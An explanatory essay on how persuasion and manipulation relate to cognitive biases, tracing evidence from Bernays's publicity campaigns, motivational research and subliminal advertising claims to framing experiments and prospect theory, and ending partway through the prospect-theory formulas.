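# How persuasion and manipulation exploit cognitive biases, from Edward Bernays to AI systems

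## Persuasion, manipulation and cognitive bias: the basic ideas

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Advertisers, campaigners and doctors practise it, and large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind current chatbots, now generate persuasive messages too. For about a century, some practitioners, including the American publicist Edward Bernays, have claimed that persuasion works best when it exploits predictable weaknesses in human judgement. Psychologists later called many of these weaknesses cognitive biases and found ways to measure them.

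The claim that persuasion exploits cognitive biases is hard to check. An advertised product may sell because the advertisement exploited a bias, told people something useful or carried a name they trusted, or because the shop stocked nothing else. Sales figures would look the same in each case, so telling these explanations apart requires clear definitions and careful use of evidence.

### Six terms at a pharmacy counter

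A customer with a headache asks a pharmacist for something to take. The shop sells a well-known brand for $8 and its own label for $3. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Brands help patients choose most appropriate OTC drugs*, Claire Anderson, president of the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, explains that branded and generic medicines work the same way when their active ingredient, strength and formulation match. Suppose all three match here and the pharmacist earns more on the brand.

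In its wide sense, persuasion is anything a pharmacist says to steer a customer's purchase. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, though some writers reserve it for appeals to reason.

Rational persuasion offers relevant reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. For example, a pharmacist might show a customer that two boxes of medicine list the same ingredient and dose, and mention the price. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm, for instance if neither of them knows that the customer is allergic to the ingredient.

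Manipulation influences people by bypassing or impairing their reasoning. Philosophers dispute the definition, with some requiring that the influence be hidden and others looking for trickery or pressure. A pharmacist might manipulate a customer by dwelling on how frightening a bad migraine can be and hinting that sensible people don't economise on their health. Real conversations mix manipulation with rational persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames the client about their body.

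Deception, which El-Sayed and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation, means intentionally causing a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. The pharmacist could deceive the customer by saying that the own-label tablet is weaker. The pharmacist could also do it with a true remark, such as "Plenty of doctors buy this one", made only so that the customer will infer a difference in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* calls such a statement a palter, and adds that people can also deceive by staying silent.

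Coercion controls a person through force or threats. A threat proposes to make someone worse off, while an offer proposes to make them better off. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline for comparison. Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018) illustrates this with two pharmacists. One runs a private shop and charges a reasonable $50 for an urgently needed medicine. The other holds a public post and has a duty to dispense the medicine free, but demands a $50 kickback. The customer pays $50 and has little choice in both cases, yet only the kickback looks like the kind of coercion that would entitle the customer to the money back. Coercion doesn't have to exploit a cognitive bias, since paying may be the most reasonable thing to do.

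A nudge is a change in choice architecture, which is how options are ordered, described and made easy or hard to take. It alters behaviour predictably without removing options or much changing their cost. The pharmacist could put the own-label product at eye level, or make it the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, by handing it over unless the customer asks for the brand. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, argues for a narrower definition, on which a nudge must work by making use of people's cognitive limits, biases, routines or habits. This makes the concept more precise and excludes plain information. But it also makes the mechanism part of the definition, which is awkward for anyone trying to find out whether a bias was at work, a question the broader definition leaves open.

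### Heuristics, biases and leverage

A heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) illustrates the idea with an example from vision. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks, which is sensible because distant objects do look less sharp. But this rule makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. The direction of the error can therefore be predicted from the visibility.

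Judgements of probability go wrong in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 engineers and lawyers. Some were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the engineer-heavy group. Participants gave essentially the same answers in both conditions. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, and people judged the probability that he was an engineer to be 0.5 whatever the mix. When they had no sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

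A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure from a standard such as logic, probability or the person's own settled preferences. The definition needs a standard because using a mental shortcut, or heuristic, is not in itself a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman call heuristics generally "quite useful", and El-Sayed and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stronger view that, under uncertainty, simple rules and experience can beat elaborate analysis.

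Cognitive biases can be exploited because they are predictable. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out across a crowd of customers, but a bias pushes many people the same way, so whoever controls its trigger can change the overall result without knowing anything about the individuals. The trigger is often wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients more readily choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", an instance of the framing effect. The order of the options can also influence choices, and so can the default, if people tend to leave things as they are. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, point out that people always choose in a setting someone has arranged, whether or not that person meant to influence them. However, a bias can be perfectly predictable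 in direction and still change very few purchases.

### Four routes, and a test for exploiting a bias

Suppose the customer leaves with the $8 brand. At least four routes could have led there, and each leaves somewhat different traces.

| Route | How the brand gets sold | What would point to this route |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The pharmacist mentions that only the brand comes in a childproof bottle | Customers who already knew this don't respond |
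| Trust in the source | The customer knows nothing about painkillers and defers to a trained person | The effect shrinks once customers learn that the pharmacist earns more on the brand |
| Control over the options | The own label is in a back room, ten minutes' wait away | The effect goes when both boxes are equally easy to get |
| Exploitation of a bias | The customer knows the tablets are identical and takes the familiar name anyway | The effect survives full information, and customers disown the reason for it |

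By the test used in the last row, an influence exploits a bias if it works through a feature that the person would not, on reflection, count as a reason. A patient who chose surgery after hearing the survival figure would be unlikely to defend the choice by saying that the surgeon had used the word "survival". Most customers, however, would name the pharmacist's training as a reason for taking the advice.

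The test is easy to misapply to shopping data. The Tan Sheet's *Study Links Private-Label OTC Purchases To Pharma Knowledge* reports a marketing study in which doctors and pharmacists bought own-label headache remedies significantly more often than average consumers. Ordinary shoppers may buy the brand because they don't know that the ingredients match, which would be a lack of information and not a bias toward the brand name. The researchers suggested that "misinformation" in advertising may support the price of brands. The purchases would reflect a bias only if shoppers knew the facts, still paid the extra $5, and on reflection couldn't say what they paid it for.

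The test resembles philosophical accounts on which manipulation interferes with people's responses to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are many notions of a reason and that it is unclear which one these accounts should use. Relying on the person's own reflective view settles which notion counts, but people differ, and the reflection is usually hypothetical. For example, one customer may decide that the comfort of a familiar box is well worth $5, in which case no bias has left that customer worse off.

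An appeal to emotion doesn't automatically fail the test either, since a frightening picture of a diseased lung may direct fear at something worth fearing. The test concerns how an influence works, not whether it does harm. A default that supplies the cheaper tablet may exploit a customer's inertia and still save them money.

The routes also combine. A customer may accept that default out of inertia, to avoid the bother of asking, or because it looks like the pharmacist's recommendation. The same default can therefore work through a bias, through control over the options and through trust, and the sales figures don't show how much each contributes.

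### Careful thought and surface cues

One account from social psychology holds that people who are able and motivated to think about an issue respond mainly to the quality of the arguments, while others rely on surface cues such as who is speaking. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested this in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* by giving undergraduates strong or weak arguments for a position they were inclined to oppose. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann then tested it on advertising in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. They showed students a magazine advertisement with good or poor arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or by average citizens. Argument quality made more difference to students with a stake in the product, while the endorser made more difference to those without one.

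Chaiken (1980) had found a similar result by pitting a speaker's likability against the number of arguments. Students with little involvement were persuaded more by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one, while for highly involved students the five arguments were slightly more persuasive. Chaiken also found evidence that opinion change lasts longer when it is based on the content of the message.

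The account has held up, though less strongly than the early experiments suggested. It predicts that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a mixed outcome from Many Labs 3, a multi-laboratory project. Among 2,365 participants, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, but the predicted interaction with need for cognition was not reliably different from zero. Other researchers then improved the design, and *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* repeated the improved study in nine places with 1,219 people. It found the interaction, but the effect was much smaller than first reported.

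Relying on a surface cue is not necessarily a bias. Deferring to a pharmacist about painkillers takes little thought and is often wise, whereas deferring to a footballer about them is harder to defend. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit the two-route models with a great deal but argue for a single route in which cues and arguments both serve as evidence. If they are right, the useful question about a cue is whether it deserves the weight a person gives it, which is close to asking whether the person would still give it that weight after reflection.

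### Reading the numbers

Studies of influence report their results in several ways. Suppose 100 customers find a brand at eye level and 50 buy it, while another 100 find it on the bottom shelf and 40 buy it. The difference is 10 percentage points (pp), or a relative increase of 25%, which sounds larger. The odds of buying are 50 to 50, or 1, in the eye-level group and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, in the bottom-shelf group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5.

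An odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies the odds of buying by 1.5, not the number of buyers, and its practical effect depends on how many customers already bought the brand. If 4% did, the share would rise to just under 6%.

For attitudes, researchers often report the standardised effect, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If two groups of customers rate a brand from 0 to 100, their averages are 55 and 50, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 5/25, or 0.2, which is small by convention. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the higher group would score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The advantage of strong over weak arguments in Many Labs 3 converts to a d of roughly 0.37. A 5-point shift on an attitude scale, often also written as 5 pp,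 does not mean that 5% of people changed what they bought.

Sample size matters as much as the reported difference. With only 100 customers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference in sales runs from about 4 points in the opposite direction to 24 points in favour. A shop could not tell from this evidence whether rearranging its shelves would increase sales.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

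Archives show what persuaders intended, did and told their clients, but they are poor evidence of whether the persuasion worked. A publicist who takes credit for a rise in sales has a motive to exaggerate and usually has no comparison group to show what sales would have been without the campaign.

Laboratory experiments make the comparison by randomly assigning people to read different wordings. If nothing else differs, a difference in choices larger than chance would produce comes from the wording. This is the best available way to isolate a bias, but the choices are often hypothetical and the effects short-lived. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in Google DeepMind's own controlled experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Researchers also cannot ethically set out to do participants serious harm, which limits what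 they can test. The published record overstates the effects too, because studies with positive results are published more often than others (publication bias).

Field trials use randomisation to study real decisions, such as what people buy or sign up for, so they provide much better evidence of practical importance. They tend to provide less evidence of how an influence works. A trial of the pharmacist's default could show that it sold more own-label tablets without separating the effects of inertia, convenience and implied advice. Registering a trial in advance helps against publication bias because the plan stays on record whatever the result. *Expert Advice* (Ammi, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, will compare pharmacists' recommendations of branded or generic medicines when customers word the question in different ways.

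Cataloguing the designs of shopping sites or the replies of chatbots shows which tactics are in use and how common they are, but not whether they work. For AI systems, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is how much its attempts change people's beliefs and behaviour. They measure this change after a conversation and call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy, because honest arguments may have produced some of it.

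## The historical record: Bernays, motivational research and the fear of hidden persuaders

Edward Bernays (1891–1995) described his methods in print more fully than most persuaders do, which makes it possible to compare what he did with what he achieved. He came to the United States from Vienna as an infant. His mother was the sister of Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, and his father was the brother of Freud's wife. During the First World War he held a junior post at the Committee on Public Information, the US government's propaganda agency, and in 1919 he opened a publicity office in New York. He later became known as the "father of public relations", although the historian Scott Cutlip, quoted in van der Padt's *Words As (Rubber) Bullets* (2021), counted seven publicity agencies before his.

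### Bernays's method

In *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928) used bacon to illustrate his belief that a seller should influence the people whom customers already follow. An old-fashioned advertiser would fill newspaper pages with claims that bacon is cheap and good. The new kind of salesman would ask who influences what people eat, settle on physicians, and get them to say in public that bacon is wholesome. Bernays thought it a "mathematical certainty" that large numbers of people would then do as their doctors advised.

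In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), Bernays turned this approach into a procedure. The practitioner first works out how much money, staff and time a campaign has, then studies the subject and sets an exact goal, such as how much a Red Cross drive must raise and by when. The practitioner next uses polls, questionnaires and interviews to learn what the public already thinks, what drives those attitudes and whom people listen to. Bernays's list of possible sources of ideas ran from the editorial page of the *New York Times* to bartenders and the comic strip *Little Orphan Annie*. Interviews with editors, clergy and union officials also show which of these leaders might run a campaign of their own.

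The research then supplies the themes, which Bernays compared to the story line of a novel. A theme has to appeal to people's motives, including unconscious ones. Once the themes are set, the practitioner plans tactics, deciding which media to use, when to act and how to write (in sixteen-word sentences, for the average reader). The most important tactic is to create news. An event that "juts out of the pattern of routine" gets into the papers and so reaches far more people than attend it. Group leaders can then stage further events on the same theme.

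In *Propaganda*, Bernays describes a hypothetical campaign to sell pianos by first making the music room fashionable. Well-known decorators would exhibit period music rooms hung with rare tapestries, and a famous violinist and a society leader would come to the opening. Influential architects would start including music rooms in their plans, perhaps with a niche for the piano, and lesser architects would copy them. A householder with a music room would then naturally think of buying a piano, and Bernays wrote that the thought would "come to him as his own idea."

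Very little of this requires a cognitive bias. The bacon plan relies on trust in doctors, which most people would defend on reflection. The music room works partly by changing people's options, since a house built with a niche for a piano makes a piano easier to own. Bernays also recommended informing people, and praised a maker of work shoes who set up a bureau to publish accurate advice on foot care, which persuaded police and fire chiefs that their men ought to have good shoes. The bacon plan does need concealment, because patients would probably give less weight to a doctor's praise of bacon if they knew that a meat packer had asked for it.

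One of Bernays's cases does look like a framing effect. During the war, he reported, the British public criticised the army's "evacuation hospitals" for treating the wounded too hastily. The criticism vanished when the authorities renamed them "evacuation posts", though the care hadn't changed. But the new name was arguably more accurate, because it led people to expect only emergency treatment. Bernays's account therefore can't show whether the public was swayed by the wording alone or learned something from it.

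His evidence of success has a similar weakness. When velvet went out of fashion, its manufacturers hired an agent in Paris who induced couturiers to use it and titled women to wear it. American stores and magazines followed, and by Bernays's account a trickle of velvet became a flood. But fashions change anyway, so nobody knows how much velvet American women would have bought without the agent. A national soap-carving contest for Procter & Gamble's Ivory soap drew about 500 entries in its first year and more than 4,000 in its fourth, which shows that the contest was popular but not how much more soap the company sold.

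Bernays was less sure of his power than his most quoted lines suggest. *Propaganda* opens by describing an "invisible government" that moulds people's minds, but in later chapters Bernays concedes "a wide margin of error" and warns that the public will not simply do as it is told. He would have told corset makers that they couldn't bring back the old-style corset. Both the boasts and the warnings suited his business of selling advice, because the boasts attracted clients and the warnings gave him an excuse if a campaign failed.

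### Wartime propaganda, Lippmann and Freud

Bernays traced the new profession of public relations to the First World War. Government agencies appealed to Americans through every medium and recruited the leaders of clubs, churches and trades, who brought their followers with them. He wrote that the "astounding success" of this campaign made intelligent people wonder whether the same technique would work in peacetime. He offered no test of that success. A country at war has many reasons to rally behind its government, and nobody had compared towns that received the propaganda with towns that didn't.

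Bernays drew his theory from several writers. Wilfred Trotter and Gustave Le Bon, who wrote about crowds, had concluded that a group follows impulse and habit more than thought, and that its first impulse is usually to copy a trusted leader. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people respond to simplified pictures of the world, which he called stereotypes. Freud's school held that people hide their motives from themselves. A man may believe that he wants a car for transport, for instance, when he really wants a symbol of success. Van der Padt argues that Lippmann influenced Bernays far more than Freud did, although popular accounts make Freud the main influence. Van der Padt also points out that Bernays paid a psychoanalyst for advice when he needed it.

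Bernays also argued that his trade was part of democracy. In 1928 he reasoned that nobody has time to test every brand of soap or study every public question, so people let leaders and advertisers narrow the choice for them. By 1947 he was calling the engineering of consent "the very essence of the democratic process", because it rests on the freedom to persuade. He accepted that demagogues could use the same techniques, and insisted that persuasion must never replace education. Whether this defence holds is an ethical question, but Bernays also made a factual claim about how practitioners behave. He said in 1928 that they label their material so that editors know who sent it and why, but he broke that rule himself the following year.

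### The "Torches of Freedom" march

George Washington Hill, president of the American Tobacco Company, wanted more women to smoke his Lucky Strikes in the street. According to the American Historical Association, women in 1929 could respectably smoke at home and in some public places, such as hotel lobbies, but not in the street. *Edward Bernays* (Mostegel, 2019) reports that Bernays then asked the psychoanalyst A. A. Brill, a former pupil of Freud, why women wanted to smoke. Brill replied that because people equated cigarettes with men, cigarettes became "torches of freedom" for women.

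Bernays then arranged a protest. His secretary, Bertha Hunt, signed a telegram to thirty debutantes from a list that *Vogue* supplied. It invited them to light "another torch of freedom" on Fifth Avenue on Easter Sunday, 31 March, and so "fight another sex taboo". Neither Hunt nor the telegram was to mention American Tobacco. About ten women marched. Hunt told the *New York World* that the idea had come to her when a man in the street asked her to put out her cigarette.

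In his 1965 memoirs, Bernays claimed that the march "caused a national stir" and made front pages, and later writers repeated the story for decades. Murphree (2015), in *Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march*, checked his account against newspaper coverage. She confirmed that Bernays had staged the event carefully and that it received significant coverage. But the coverage was much less admiring than he had said, and one headline in the *World* was "Paraders Ignore 10 Girl Smokers". She concluded that the march probably never had the influence he claimed.

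Several reporters guessed that the women were advertising cigarettes. Michael Kliegl, in the University of Kent's *Torches of Freedom, or the self-perpetuating promotional power of science*, quotes the *Los Angeles Times*, which presumed that a cigarette company was employing them. The *Chicago Daily Tribune* mentioned them among the usual advertisers at the parade, and the *New York Times* gave them one sentence. But the *Buffalo Courier* used "Torches of Freedom" as a headline that week, and a photograph of one marcher and her husband ran in papers from Montana to Georgia. Kliegl therefore goes too far when he calls the campaign a complete failure and says its slogan never reached print.

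Murphree examined more than 250 articles, many of them copies of the same wire stories, and found most of them in Bernays's own scrapbooks. She notes in *Teaching the Article* that his clipping services probably missed a good deal. But a publicist had little reason to leave out praise, and this bias makes the lukewarm coverage in his scrapbooks fairly strong evidence against his version.

Press coverage was only a step towards the real aim of changing how women behaved. The figures for women's smoking in this period are poor. *Patterns of Tobacco Use Among Women and Girls*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 2001 report on women and smoking, calls the evidence from before 1935 anecdotal. That year *Fortune* magazine ran a national survey, and the *Milwaukee Journal* began asking women in its own city whether they smoked.

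| Year | Women who smoked | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 6% | Worked out from women's estimated share of all cigarettes |
| 1929 | 16% | Worked out in the same way |
| 1930 | 2% | Reconstructed from a survey in 1955 |
| 1935 | 18% | *Fortune* national survey |
| 1935 | 20% | *Milwaukee Journal* survey of one city |

The estimates for 1929 and 1930 can't both be right, and no one could find the effect of a single parade in numbers this rough. They do suggest that the growth began before the parade. *Mixed messages for women* (Ernster, 1985) reports that women smoked 5% of all cigarettes in 1923, 12% by 1929 and at least 14% in 1931. Their share rose by a little over one percentage point a year before the parade and about one a year after it, with no sign of a jump. Even the 12% is uncertain, because a shop sign for Marlboro cigarettes from about 1926, reproduced in *Marlboro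 Cigarettes* (Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society), had already put women's share at 15%.

The rise in women's smoking also had many other causes. Ernster describes women taking up cigarettes during the war, and students campaigning for the right to smoke at college. Bryn Mawr, a women's college, opened smoking rooms in 1925. Marlboro was advertising directly to women by 1927, and in 1928 Lucky Strike began promoting cigarettes to them as a way to stay slim, with the slogan "Reach for a Lucky Instead of a Sweet." Among white women, smoking rose most sharply in the generation born between 1910 and 1914, who were teenagers at the time of the march and were growing up with all of these influences at once.

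The most direct evidence on the taboo is a survey of 500 people in four cities, which Ernster dates to the 1930s. It found that 81% of the women still disapproved of women smoking in public, the attitude Bernays had set out to change. The march may have encouraged some women to smoke outdoors, but there is no good evidence that it broke the taboo or sold a measurable number of cigarettes. American Heritage's *Public Relations Campaign* (2024) calls the march the most overrated campaign in American history and suggests that the legend survived because Bernays kept telling it.

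### Ernest Dichter and motivational research

Bernays consulted a psychoanalyst about one campaign. Ernest Dichter, a psychologist who moved from Vienna to the United States in 1938, built a business on using psychoanalytic methods to look for the unconscious reasons behind purchases. This work became known as motivational research. Its main tool was the depth interview, a long, open-ended conversation that replaced the questionnaire. Dichter founded the Institute for Motivational Research in 1946, and Hagley Museum and Library's *Ideas on Motivating People with Ernest Dichter* records that his staff also gave consumers batteries of psychological tests.

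Dichter's first commission was for Ivory soap, which Bernays had promoted with carving contests. Market researchers usually asked shoppers why they bought one soap and not another. Dichter thought this useless, according to Longform's *Retail Therapy*, and instead held about a hundred conversations about people's most recent baths and showers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dichter, Ernest*, he heard that children liked their baths best on birthdays and at Christmas, and that young women washed with special care before going out at the weekend. Dichter concluded that bathing still carried an old ritual meaning, the washing away of sins. He advised Procter & Gamble to tell customers, "Be smart and get a fresh start with Ivory soap."

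The interviews support the observations about birthdays and weekends much better than they support the theory about sin. A young woman may wash carefully before a date simply because she wants to be clean. The entry calls the campaign a classic, but fame among advertisers isn't evidence of sales. Even a rise in sales wouldn't have confirmed the theory, because people might have liked "a fresh start" as a cheerful description of a bath.

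Dichter's work for Chrysler shows how loosely the interpretations fitted the facts. Car dealers had noticed that a convertible in the window drew men into the showroom, where most of them bought a sedan. Dichter decided that men saw the convertible as a symbolic mistress and the sedan as a wife. The advertising trade publisher WARC says the same research found that convertibles stood for youth and freedom. Either reading fits the dealers' observation, and so does the simpler possibility that men enjoyed looking at a convertible but needed a more practical car.

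Clients bought Ernest Dichter's advice on a wide range of problems. His papers at the Hagley Museum and Library include a study of how supermarket shoppers respond to music, a proposal for Downyflake muffins, and a report on private versus municipal ownership. The *Creative Memo on Lay's Products*, one of about 2,000 reports in the collection, recommended an advertising policy for potato chips. Michael Moss describes the memo in *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013). Dichter thought that people felt guilty about enjoying chips and worried that they were fattening, greasy, expensive and hard to stop eating. He suggested saying "toasted" instead of "fried", and selling smaller bags.

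Most of those worries are ordinary reasons that any shopper could have given in a questionnaire. Replacing "fried" with "toasted" comes close to exploiting a framing effect, while the other remedy, a smaller bag, changes the options and might help a customer who wants to eat less. If a company tried both at once and sold more chips, it would not learn from the sales whether guilt had mattered.

Survey researchers objected at the time. One was Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist also from Vienna, who had used long interviews to study shoppers before Dichter did. He wanted statistical proof of what the interviews suggested. Dichter dismissed this as "naive empiricism", according to *Sex and advertising*. In the 1950s Alfred Politz, a prominent market researcher, argued that motivational researchers were presenting hypotheses as findings. A few in-depth interviews might suggest why people buy soap,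 but only a representative sample and a proper test could show whether that was true.

Such a test is hard to design for unconscious motives, because people can't settle the matter by reflecting on their own reasons. Suppose a customer denies that she buys soap to wash away her sins. She may be hiding the motive from herself, as Dichter's theory allows, or Dichter may be wrong. If a researcher counts her denial as support for the theory, she has no way to contradict it.

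### Packard, Vicary and subliminal advertising

In 1957 the journalist Vance Packard attacked motivational research in *The Hidden Persuaders*, a bestseller that accused advertisers and politicians of using psychology to bypass people's judgement. Packard collected many examples of the researchers' work and asked whether it was right. His accounts of the results were less reliable, because many of his stories came from the researchers themselves or from the trade press. He reported doubts about the researchers' methods, but the book still brought Dichter's claims to a much larger audience than Dichter's clients and made them sound more alarming.

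One of Packard's examples came from James Vicary, a market researcher who had filmed women in supermarkets and counted how often they blinked. Vicary said that the rate fell from a normal 32 blinks a minute to about 14, and concluded that the shoppers had entered a light trance. In September 1957 he called a press conference and said that a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, had spent six weeks flashing the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen during films, for 1/3,000 of a second at a time. Messages shown too briefly or faintly for people to notice are called subliminal. Vicary claimed that popcorn sales had risen by about 58% and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%.

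Vicary released no data that would have let others check his figures. Even if they had been accurate, the film, the weather or the crowd could have changed what people bought, and he described no comparison that would have ruled this out. Henry Link, a psychologist who headed the Psychological Corporation, challenged him to repeat the test under controlled conditions, and the repeat produced no increase in sales. In 1962 Vicary admitted to the magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful, and called the whole thing a gimmick.

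A 1958 broadcast suggests why so many people found the claim believable. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation told viewers that a programme would contain a hidden message, then flashed "Phone now" 352 times. Telephone use didn't rise. But nearly 500 viewers wrote in, and about half of them said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn claim.

Later experiments tested subliminal messages properly. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave volunteers self-help tapes with hidden messages that the makers claimed would improve either memory or self-esteem. The researchers switched the labels on half the tapes, and neither the volunteers nor the staff they dealt with knew which tapes were mislabelled. After a month of listening, the hidden messages had made no difference, but the visible label led many volunteers to believe that they had improved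 in whatever it promised.

There is some evidence that subliminal cues have a narrow effect. Johan Karremans and colleagues (2006) flashed the name of a soft drink, Lipton Ice, for 23 milliseconds at a time while students did a computer task. The flashes made students more likely to choose that drink over another, but only if they were already thirsty. These were small laboratory studies in which people chose immediately afterwards, and later work by the same group found that the cue had little effect on people who already had a favourite drink. Charles Trappey's 1996 review of 23 studies had found an average correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal advertising and consumer choice, which is close to zero. A hidden cue may influence a thirsty person's choice between two drinks they like about equally, but nobody has shown that it can make a cinema audience go out and buy popcorn.

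### Army films and election panels

By the time Packard's book appeared, social scientists had been measuring mass persuasion for more than a decade. Some of the best evidence came from the US Army, which showed recruits the *Why We Fight* films during the Second World War. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed a film to some units but not to comparable ones, then gave both groups questionnaires that appeared unrelated to the film. They published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

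The films taught facts very well. One of them, *The Battle of Britain*, explained that the German air force had failed to destroy British planes on the ground because the British kept them scattered around their airfields. About 78% of the men who had seen the film knew this, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. The films had smaller effects on opinions about the events they covered and hardly any on broader attitudes to the war. The army was showing them to make men more willing to fight, but they did not noticeably do so.

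This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the films worked by giving people new information. A recruit who knew nothing about British airfields could learn about them from a single viewing, but his willingness to fight depended on his family, his friends and everything else he had heard about the war. The men who missed the film had still lived through years of wartime newspapers and radio, so the experiment measured the effect of one more film rather than of propaganda as a whole.

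Hovland's group also tested whether a persuasive message should mention opposing arguments. In early 1945, soldiers heard one of two radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would continue long after Germany's defeat. One talk gave only the arguments for this view, while the other also mentioned the arguments against it. Both moved opinion by about the same amount overall, but the one-sided talk worked better on men who already agreed and on those who hadn't finished high school, while the two-sided talk worked better on men who initially disagreed and on the better educated.

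In 1940 Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same 600 or so residents of Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November, as Franklin Roosevelt ran against Wendell Willkie. *The People's Choice* (1944), which he wrote with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, reported that about half of the voters already knew in May how they would vote and did not change their minds. Only about 8% switched parties during the campaign. For most people, months of speeches and broadcasts reinforced a choice they had already made, or led them to one that could have been predicted from their background.

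These results are hard to reconcile with an invisible government that moulds people's minds, but the study could not measure the campaign's full effect. Everyone in Erie County was exposed to it, so there was no comparison group, and two strong opposing campaigns could have left most votes unchanged. Researchers could distinguish weak campaigns from strong ones that offset each other only much later, when they began running randomised trials of political advertising. Many elections are also decided by less than 8%.

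The Ohio interviews partly supported Bernays's advice to work through leaders, which he had been giving clients since the 1920s. Voters who changed their minds often mentioned other people, and Lazarsfeld's team proposed that ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else. But Bernays's leaders were mostly people of high standing, such as violinists, society hostesses and Paris couturiers. For *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld studied about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, to find out who the opinion leaders were. The women tended to take fashion advice from people much like themselves, and the fashion leaders were more often young than rich.

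## Laboratory experiments on framing, anchoring and social pressure

The wartime and election studies measured the effects of whole films and campaigns. From the 1970s, psychologists ran experiments on much smaller changes, such as different wordings of the same choice. In the best-known example, people chose between two ways of fighting a disease.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. In this version, 400 people would die under the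 first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

In both versions, 200 people live and 400 die under the sure programme. Yet 72% of students chose it when the wording described lives saved, and only 22% when it described deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

A difference of 50 percentage points shows that wording affected many of these people's choices, but it doesn't show which of them chose wrongly. Refusing to gamble with 200 lives is defensible, and so is taking a risk to save everyone. Tversky and Kahneman thought people would want their preferences not to depend on the wording, but would often be unsure which preference to give up. They cautioned that such reversals are not necessarily irrational, because looking for every other way to describe a problem takes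 effort.

Another problem in the same paper has a right answer. Each student made two decisions at once. In one they could take a sure $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and in the other a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students, 73%, took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair offers a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better on both counts, but only 3% picked it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a different group the combined odds, all 86 people chose the better pair. Presumably anyone who chose the worse pair would change their mind after seeing them, so this is a much clearer case of a bias than the disease problem. In a scaled-down version where one participant in ten played for real money, 60% still chose the worse pair.

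### Prospect theory and a worked example

Tversky and Kahneman explained these results with prospect theory, which they had first published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and wording can move that point. Reading "saved" can lead people to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while reading "die" can lead them to start from 600 living people and count each death as a loss.

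Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory a form that allows calculation. A value function, v, converts an outcome x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

Here x is the number of dollars, or in this case lives, above or below the reference point. The exponents α and β set how quickly people lose sensitivity as the numbers grow. If the exponents are below 1, the 600th life adds less value than the first. The multiplier λ sets the strength of loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to count for more than a gain of the same size.

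A weighting function, w, converts the probability p of an outcome into the weight that people give it:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

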